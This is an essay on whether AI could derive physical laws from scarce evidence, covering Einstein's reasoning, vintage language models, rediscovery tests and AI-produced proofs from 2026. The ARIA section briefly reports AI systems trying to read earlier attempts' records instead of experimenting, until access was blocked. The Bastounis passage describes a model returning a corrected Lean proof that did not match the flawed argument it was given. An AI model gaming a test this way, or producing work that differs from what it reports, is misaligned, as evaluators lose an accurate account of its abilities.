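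But being on the list means little, because Solomonoff induction lists every computable law before the first frame arrives. A short list would be more impressive, but cutting a billion hypotheses to a thousand takes about 20 bits of relevant evidence. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky himself argues that singling out the right theory for attention takes nearly as much evidence as justifying belief in it. If he is right, three frames that cannot justify belief in general relativity also cannot single it out from the enormous number of other theories the superintelligence would have thought of.

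### Getting by with fewer experiments

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to real research and list ways thought can replace experiments or speed them up. Most of these can be tested against historical cases.

Their first suggestion is to look for the answer in old data. Einstein did this in November 1915. *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) traces his calculation of Mercury's orbit to one he made in 1913 with his friend Michele Besso, using the earlier, mistaken theory. He kept the framework, put in the new equations and got the right answer without any new observations.

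The same data had helped Einstein less in 1913. As Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn describe in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), a numerical slip first gave him 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times Mercury's entire observed motion, and he wrote "independently checked" beside it. The theory actually gives the 18 arcseconds mentioned earlier, and Einstein kept quiet about that result. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), a comment on their work, treats it as a refutation. Janssen and Renn think it was disappointing but not especially troubling, which seems fairer, because in 1913 dust near the Sun could still have explained the rest of the unexplained motion.

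One objection to testing theories against old data is that people can adjust a theory until it fits. *That Alien Message* offers a good answer. In the story, physicists show brilliant students only the first 32 of a grid's 256 rows, then check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Real scientists can also hold back part of their data if they have enough. Einstein couldn't do this with Mercury's unexplained motion, because it was a single number.

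Another suggestion is to find a quicker test that is just as reliable. General relativity predicts that clocks run slower closer to the ground, and in 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested this without an eclipse, in a 22.5-metre tower at Harvard. They compared the frequencies of gamma rays at the top and bottom, which should differ by about 2.5 parts in a thousand trillion. But quick tests often depend on inventions that take a long time to arrive. Pound and Rebka needed gamma rays with a very steady frequency, and Rudolf Mössbauer discovered how to produce them only in 1958. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that clocks on satellites could test the theory in less than a day, but in 1919 there were no satellites or atomic clocks.

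Running many unreliable tests in parallel can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If each test is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority of five is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Genome researchers rely on this when they read the same stretch of DNA many times. But tests often share a fault, and repeating them doesn't remove it. Taking more plates with the out-of-focus telescope at Sobral in 1919 would have made the measurement more precise without correcting the error caused by the poor focus.

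A reasoner can also run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards. In 2014 researchers in Massachusetts switched off about 18,000 genes in one population of cancer cells, a different gene in each cell, and added a drug. After two weeks they read the survivors' genetic labels to find which switched-off genes had made them resistant. This one experiment replaced thousands, but the cells still took as long to grow as usual.

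Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine asking a laboratory for a single bacterium that can make every drug on a long list. Getting yeast to make the raw material for one malaria drug, artemisinin, took roughly 150 person-years. A better designer could reduce the trial and error that made up much of that work, but the example suggests that building a tool to speed up experiments may itself require many experiments.

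Finally, engineers can sometimes skip a test by designing for every answer. The American navigation satellite NTS-2, launched in 1977, carried a circuit that could correct its clock for relativity. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1 per cent of the prediction, and switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two clocks, but the principle is the same. This approach was easy because the engineers had only two possibilities to cover.

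Planning experiments is harder when nobody knows what the possibilities are. The two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976 each carried three different experiments to look for life, because no one could quickly send a better one. One of the three gave the result its designers expected from living things, but a separate instrument found no organic material of Martian origin. Most scientists concluded that unusual soil chemistry had produced the apparent sign of life. In 2008 another lander found perchlorate in the soil. The Viking designers had not planned for this salt, which can destroy organic material when heated.

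### Two readings of Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for getting so far with so little data. In *Einstein's Speed*, another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he thinks Einstein looked at what the other laws of physics had in common and worked out what a law of gravity of the same kind would be, rather than working backwards from the motions of the planets. Einstein thought, for example, that someone in a closed room should have no way to tell whether the room is accelerating or everything else is. On this reading, the older laws were Einstein's data, and he used them unusually well.

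*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues from the scarcity of data that today's AI systems could not have done the same. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes induction, which finds a rule in many examples; deduction, which applies a rule; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors needs errors to learn from, and Newton's theory made almost none apart from Mercury's orbit, which people attributed to a supposed planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks Einstein got his starting principle by imagining what a falling person would feel. He argues that a language model, which has only text, is "structurally incapable" of that step.

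He seems right that a program fitted only to planetary positions would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory. But he underrates one piece of evidence that he mentions himself. An object's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown the two to be equal to within one part in a billion, and Newton's theory doesn't explain why. If the ratio could have been anything between 0 and 2, the chance of its being that close to 1 is one in a billion, so a theory that requires the masses to be equal gains up to 30 bits over one that does not. A learner would notice this if it also considered how much a theory has to assume, but not if it counted only prediction errors, because Newton's formula works well once someone sets the ratio to 1.

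Those 30 bits are consistent with other theories besides general relativity. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that also made the two masses equal and agreed with special relativity. It was simpler than Einstein's, but it predicted that light would not bend and that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly the wrong way. Physicists needed astronomical data to choose between the two theories.

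Yudkowsky makes Einstein's reasoning sound tidier than it was when he writes that Einstein made no mistakes that required further experimental evidence to correct. Janssen and Renn report that Einstein later gave the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning the 1913 theory. The measurement that contradicted this figure was decades old, but it helped to correct him. He also had theoretical reasons. According to Zahavy, Einstein found that the theory could not account for rotation and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed. A more careful reasoner might have noticed both problems in 1913 and saved most of two years. Yudkowsky does warn that we remember the people who got to the truth first on little evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed.

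Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens inside. But a simulation built like computer graphics, such as titotal's apple, could teach the AI something false. Einstein realised that a beam of light crossing an accelerating lift would appear to bend, because the lift moves while the light crosses it. In software that treats light as instantaneous, the beam would stay straight.

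The argument also does not show that language models cannot make the jump. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but that describes only how one person thought. Zahavy concedes that an AI could find the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the theory of electromagnetism by searching the literature. He also thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Experiments such as the Einstein test, which trains a model only on what people knew before a discovery, could help show whether a model can come up with those assumptions itself.

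### Limits on any reasoner

A reasoner that knew every law of physics still could not predict everything, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with an error in the Earth's position growing about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only 30 million years, and better reasoning about the existing measurement would not delay it. Averages can still be predictable. For example, we can forecast that July in Berlin will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

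Even with perfect measurements, an ideal reasoner might have no shortcut for predicting some systems. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. One of his examples is rule 30, a cellular automaton that works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram's software has used it to generate random numbers.

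Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The failure of one small network is weak evidence of a hard limit, and the general principle behind Wolfram's argument is a conjecture. He also accepts that irreducible systems always contain pockets where shortcuts exist. Protein folding seems to have had such a shortcut, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without tracing the molecule's movements as it folds. A capable reasoner would probably find more shortcuts. Where there are none, it could still run the steps on a fast computer, sometimes faster than they happen in nature.

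Rival theories can also make predictions too similar for any measurement to distinguish. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory of gravity with an adjustable number, ω. The larger ω is, the closer the theory's predictions are to Einstein's. In 2003 radio signals from the Cassini space probe showed that ω must be greater than about 40,000, but no measurement can rule out every larger value. A reasoner can prefer Einstein's theory because it is simpler, but a reasoner who had only a video of an apple would probably prefer Newton's for the same reason.

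In 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. It makes the same predictions as the standard version for ordinary experiments, so no amount of thought about the results of those experiments can show which version is right. But reasoning can sometimes lead to a new experiment that distinguishes between ideas people had believed were untestable. Bell devised such a test for the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen puzzle, and physicists in California first carried out an experiment of this kind in 1972.

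## Experiments in which machines rediscover known science

Researchers can give a real machine what people knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the same discovery, rather than imagine what an ideal reasoner would do. If it does, the evidence available at the time was enough, and people lacked only the idea.

### Formulas from tables of numbers

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If the result is the same in every row, it reports a law. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, and P is the time it takes to orbit, in years.

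| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*Arithmetic from modern values, rounded.*

D and P rise together, so BACON divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet.

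Kepler had been looking for a rule connecting the planets since the 1590s. BACON finds his law in three steps, but its programmers gave it the right two columns of data. In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon showed 14 people the same columns without labels, and four also found the law.

The law could also have been found without Tycho's observations. The distances Copernicus had worked out by 1543 were wrong by up to about 4 per cent, and they give values of D³/P² between 0.89 and 1.01. Anyone who had compared the distances with the periods and tolerated some error could have found the law about 76 years before Kepler published it. A very simple program therefore helps to identify a long reasoning delay, though we can't tell from it why nobody made the comparison.

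Later programs handle much harder formulas. Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu of MIT generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* Generating the data this way guaranteed that a neat formula existed.

Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* suggests that a program might find Einstein's equation in a simulated world where objects appear to get heavier as they speed up. Historical data were less clean. Walter Kaufmann measured this effect in real electrons in the early 1900s, and in 1906 he announced that his results contradicted Einstein's theory. A program that fitted formulas to his figures would have selected a rival theory, but later measurements supported Einstein's.

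In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons. A second program turned what the network had learned into a formula, which was Newton's law of gravitation. The network also worked out the masses of the bodies, which it had not been given. But the team had built in Newton's laws of motion, which took decades to develop. The training data also came from a NASA database that calculates the bodies' positions using a theory of gravity fitted to observations.

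Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that a network can predict orbits well without learning Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately, then gave it a little extra training to output the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarised them made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems.

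Because a planet keeps to its ellipse, a network that has learned Kepler's rules can predict the planet's next position without representing force. Alternatively, the network may have learned something closer to Newton's law, in a form that a little retraining did not reveal.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) worry that AI in physics is moving towards prediction without understanding. BACON and its successors produced formulas, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold, predict accurately but provide no formula. Physicists moved in the opposite direction, first predicting eclipses, then writing down laws, then deriving those laws from principles. Shalyt and colleagues know of no AI system that has contributed a new principle or mathematical framework to physics. They think the missing skill is asking the right question, which BACON's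 programmers did for it.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of whether AI has reached general intelligence. The *Einstein test* would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to the Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test would detect superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. That objection is reasonable, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test.

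In another respect, the test is too easy. By 1911 Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so a system with a complete library from that year would have his starting point. Zahavy argues that finding such a starting point is the step language models can't take. Testing that claim would require an earlier cutoff, such as 1906.

Five researchers published a more detailed version of the test in May 2026. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure. Experts then choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers which, and assemble the knowledge that existed before it. They direct the system to the unsolved problems of the time, but try not to highlight facts that look important only in hindsight. The system may also request experiments. The experts supply the result of any experiment that people of the period could have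 done. For other experiments, the system can design its own method, and the experts have to get the work done.

That last rule makes the test particularly useful for studying delays, because the test would record which evidence the system needed and when the system requested it. Nobody appears to have run the full procedure yet.

To pass, the system must find something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. Poincaré's equations would arguably meet this standard for special relativity, even though most historians don't credit him with the theory.

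### A model that knows only the nineteenth century

The best AI systems can't take the Einstein test as they are, because their training data covers relativity. Some researchers tell them to forget it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives the model a memory cutoff date and tells it to assume it never learned about anything later. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only indirectly, through cause and effect. For example, a model's answers may avoid the word "quantum" but still reflect which odd measurement of 1900 turned out to matter.

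A *vintage language model* is trained only on text published before a chosen date, so in principle its training data contains no later discoveries. Michael Hla built one, GPT-1900, to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and relativity, and described the attempt in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). The model has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900.

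Hla then trained GPT-1900 further on old physics texts. He used 32,489 example conversations to teach it to answer questions, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, his published description of one version of the model. In the last stage, the model answered physics problems, a modern language model graded the answers, and the training made answers like the highly graded ones more likely.

The test prompts describe experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model has to interpret them. One group concerns the radiation from a hot cavity, the subject of Planck's formula. Another concerns the photoelectric effect, in which brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but doesn't make them come out faster, while higher-frequency light does. Other prompts lead towards relativity.

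Most of the model's reasoning was weak, but some answers correctly suggested that light consists of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. The model did not derive Planck's formula or Einstein's equations. Hla thought it was too small to reason properly and said it showed only glimpses of intuition.

Even the glimpses may partly reflect later knowledge. In his notes to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version, Hla writes that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The physics texts for the conversational version ran up to 1905, more than four years after Planck's energy elements appeared in print. Hla also trained a companion model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, and he writes in *GPT-1905* that it learned about Planck's early work. So GPT-1900's proposal of definite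 quantities of energy may repeat something in its training text. That explanation doesn't work for the link between gravity and acceleration, since Einstein had that idea in 1907.

Both ideas could also have come from the modern grader. Choosing the best of 16 answers can convey up to 4 bits of information, so eight such choices could in principle identify one theory among a billion. Much less information would get through if the practice problems differed from the test problems. Even so, a grader with knowledge of modern physics will tend to reward answers claiming that the old physics is wrong.

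The prompts also reveal that the old theory fails, and where. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model to explain why its nineteenth-century physics fails given evidence such as the photoelectric effect. Physicists in 1900 had no one to tell them this. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether even after the Michelson–Morley experiment. Dropping it was only one of several ways to deal with the result.

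A model can also appear to rediscover a theory by luck. If it mentions packets of light in one answer out of a hundred for no good reason, the chance that at least one of a hundred answers mentions them is 63 per cent, and someone who knows the right theory will notice that answer. Shalyt and colleagues make the general point that machines can easily produce many novel ideas, and that the ability to judge which of them deserve years of work is rarer. To report the results fairly, experimenters would therefore include every answer and ask the model to pick its best one before anyone tells it which is right.

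### Larger models

In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a vintage model four times as large, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In September, Yakura and colleagues still counted it among the largest models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether the model can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but reports no such discovery.

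They did find that smaller models of this kind can learn a little computer programming from examples, although no digital computer existed before 1931. One model was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it correctly wrote the program that decodes it. Its answer differed from the example only in having a minus sign in place of a plus. This suggests that the model has some grasp of undoing an operation, but inventing computer science would require far more.

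In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. They gave several vintage models the same multiple-choice questions in school science and asked them about historical events from before their cutoffs, but they did not ask TypewriterLM to discover anything either.

| Model | Cutoff | Training text (billion tokens) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Historical events recalled |
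|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | not given | 77% | 52% | not tested |

*The science scores are for the models before they learned to hold conversations, and the recall scores are for conversational versions.*

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 per cent. GPT-1900 does no better than that on the harder ones. The questions are in modern English, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in the prose of around 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 per cent, while modern models did worse. But if a model struggles with school science, its failure to discover quantum theory is a very weak test of whether the evidence available in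 1900 was sufficient.

Better vintage models need more and cleaner text, and the supply is limited. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training a model on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30 per cent of the benefit of training it on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which must be kept out of a vintage model's training text. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as able as the original ChatGPT of 2022 but far weaker than the models of 2026.

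The missing text includes most of what Einstein read. The models were trained on English text, but Planck, Wien and Einstein published mainly in German. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books are also scientific. A physicist in 1911 with only these texts to work from would have been at a serious disadvantage.

A model trained only on texts from before a cutoff date also tends to know less about the years just before it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures how familiar a model of classical Chinese is with the events of each year. The model's familiarity starts to fall well before 1840, because much of its material on the last dynasty consists of court chronicles that end in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Physics probably has the same problem. Many of the textbooks that explained the work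 of 1905 to 1911 came out later, so a physics model would know least about those years, which are the most important for general relativity.

### Leaks

A failure is hard to interpret if the model is weak, and so is a success if later information has leaked into the training data. An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. The larger version can state some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Leaks happen when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction.

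Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume publications. The library data sometimes gave the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the Victorian era. This error is especially problematic for an Einstein test because scientific journals are also series. The *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's papers of 1905 and his full account of general relativity in 1916, began in the eighteenth century.

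Measured leakage is low. None of the models gave a fully correct account of more than about 0.1 per cent of the events after their cutoffs. But the same models also recall few events from before their cutoffs, so their training data may contain far more about later events than they can reproduce. A single review article about relativity in that data would also compromise a rediscovery test more than a hundred articles about Roosevelt.

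Conversational training can also let in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a current model, to grade talkie's answers, and after this training the early version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built nearly all their sample answers from words in pre-1913 source passages. Their experience suggests that a clean test is possible but slow to prepare.

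A series of vintage models with different cutoffs would be more useful than a single one. Suppose a model with a cutoff of 1911 arrives at general relativity and an otherwise identical one with a cutoff of 1905 doesn't. Something published in between must have made the difference, and researchers could give the earlier model the papers from those years one at a time to find out what it was. This would give a date for "sufficient data" that didn't depend on a historian's judgment, although the date would be earlier for a more capable model. Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team of economic historians, already has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, but at 4 billion parameters they are probably too small for this.

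### Puzzles that had no solution

Every rediscovery experiment so far uses a question that someone has already answered, so the choice of question reveals to the machine that an answer exists and that the available evidence is enough to find it. Einstein had no such assurance, and neither did Le Verrier when he searched for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

The obvious remedy is to include puzzles that led nowhere. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists said they had seen its effects. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. The observers still reported seeing the rays, which do not exist. A model trained only on text up to 1903 should be able to identify which is more likely to need new physics, Blondlot's results or the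 measurements of heat radiation. If it proposes new physics for both, it hasn't discovered quantum theory in any useful sense, even if it gets Planck's answer right.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) tests AI systems on invented rules instead of historical discoveries. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, created five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, so remembering textbooks doesn't help. An AI system chooses experiments, runs them with simulated instruments, and has up to 24 hours to work out the rules. The instruments are fast, so the test comes close to measuring reasoning without the wait for evidence.

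Scores for the commercial models behind the system rose markedly over roughly the six months before June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

ARIA's scoring is generous because it takes the best of three attempts in each world and doesn't subtract points for wrong guesses at the rules. In early runs, some systems also tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, until ARIA blocked their access. Still, these results are better evidence that machines can find unknown rules than anything from the vintage models, because the systems are much more capable and couldn't have read the answers.

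Shalyt and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on both invented worlds and historical reconstructions. They argue that if the systems pass both kinds of test and still produce no deep new theory of the real world, the obstacle may be physics itself, because the remaining theories are too complicated or can't be tested. That would be a reasonable suspicion, but a more mundane explanation is that test designers make sure the rules can be found with the instruments they provide, and scientists have no such guarantee in the real world.

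Two other designs let researchers use the strongest models without training one from scratch. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms and ask a model to reconstruct the solution. This removes the easiest clues, but a model trained on text containing the solution may still recognise the problem in plain words.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. He wants to know whether it generates the right questions, since he thinks science needs a B student who notices what everyone else missed more than an A+ student with all the answers. The main difficulty is timing, because scientists discuss their results and post drafts long before publication, and a few months later the next generation of models will have been trained on the paper.

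## Observations of AI systems at work in research

In 2026 AI systems began to settle open questions, which a rediscovery test cannot replicate because its answers are already known. They have made the most progress in mathematics, where a proof requires no experiment. Gains have so far been smaller in fields that depend more on the physical world.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that one of the company's unreleased AI systems had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

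OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Nearly 100 agents (copies of a model that work largely on their own) first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

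Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, as many as one person works in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. Nobody knows how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a mathematician's, but much of the speed must have come from having so many agents.

The agents also started from a well-explored problem. In 2022 two mathematicians finished a heavily computer-assisted, 177-page proof that a version of the Euler equations breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) describes it as the result of a decade-long research programme. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Clay problem to be solved. The mathematicians in the rumour, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster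 of New York University, had just proved three related results. They held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI's agents therefore probably saved a few years of human work, though nobody can know how long the last step would have taken.

Mathematicians soon believed the theorem, but they found the 166-page written proof very hard to learn from. The written proof may also contain errors, because the AI wrote the Lean proof separately and Lean checked only that one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When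 they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the Lean version might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the written version controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but people who want to build on its intermediate steps will have to check those steps themselves.

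In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Quanta counted 377 results, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counted 706, and The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts. The counts may differ because one result can have several write-ups. OpenAI provided Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that the others could contain errors.

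### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When extended to complex numbers, this function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these other points have real part 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, well below √x, which is a million.

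Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He chose which approaches to try, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no written proof, and said he had not yet mastered the mathematics.

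Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions that people should ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published the formal statement 16 months before the proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his argument.
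- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
- Does it prove that statement, with no altered definitions? Two comparison programs confirmed that it does.
- Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted it.

On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full. ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some repeat checks were still running a day later, but that those that had finished found no errors. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also repeated the checks and found no errors.

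The table shows what people outside the companies had checked by early December 2026.

| Result | Proof in Lean | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | mathematicians believe the theorem | not fully checked, and differs from the Lean proof in places |
| OpenAI's October results | by 12 November, nobody had run Buzzard's last two tests on many of them | in many cases unchecked |
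| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | passed all four tests | none published |

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, called the written proof readable but incomplete.

The Clay Institute will not consider a prize for the Riemann proof until at least two years after its publication in a suitable journal, and mathematicians must also generally accept the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that nobody has yet published a readable version. Two years is much longer than six weeks, but other mathematicians can use the theorem without waiting for the prize.

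### What the proofs saved, and what people have learned from them

In October Tao guessed that no one would prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. If that would have held without Alpöge and Claude, they brought the proof forward by 24 years. But a capable reasoner could not simply have written the proof down in 1859, when Riemann posed the hypothesis. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematicians need earlier theorems much as physicists need data, but a good enough mathematician can produce the missing theorems at a desk.

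Tao also said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof, and compared the method to strip-mining. His judgement may have been premature. By early December, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, people had cut the 17 million lines to 300,000, and in one version to 76,000, less than 1 per cent of the original. Some leading mathematicians were also starting to understand the argument.

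A rival proof shows that AI can also speed up the search for mistakes. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the 940-page draft for months and thought it credible. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft online on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

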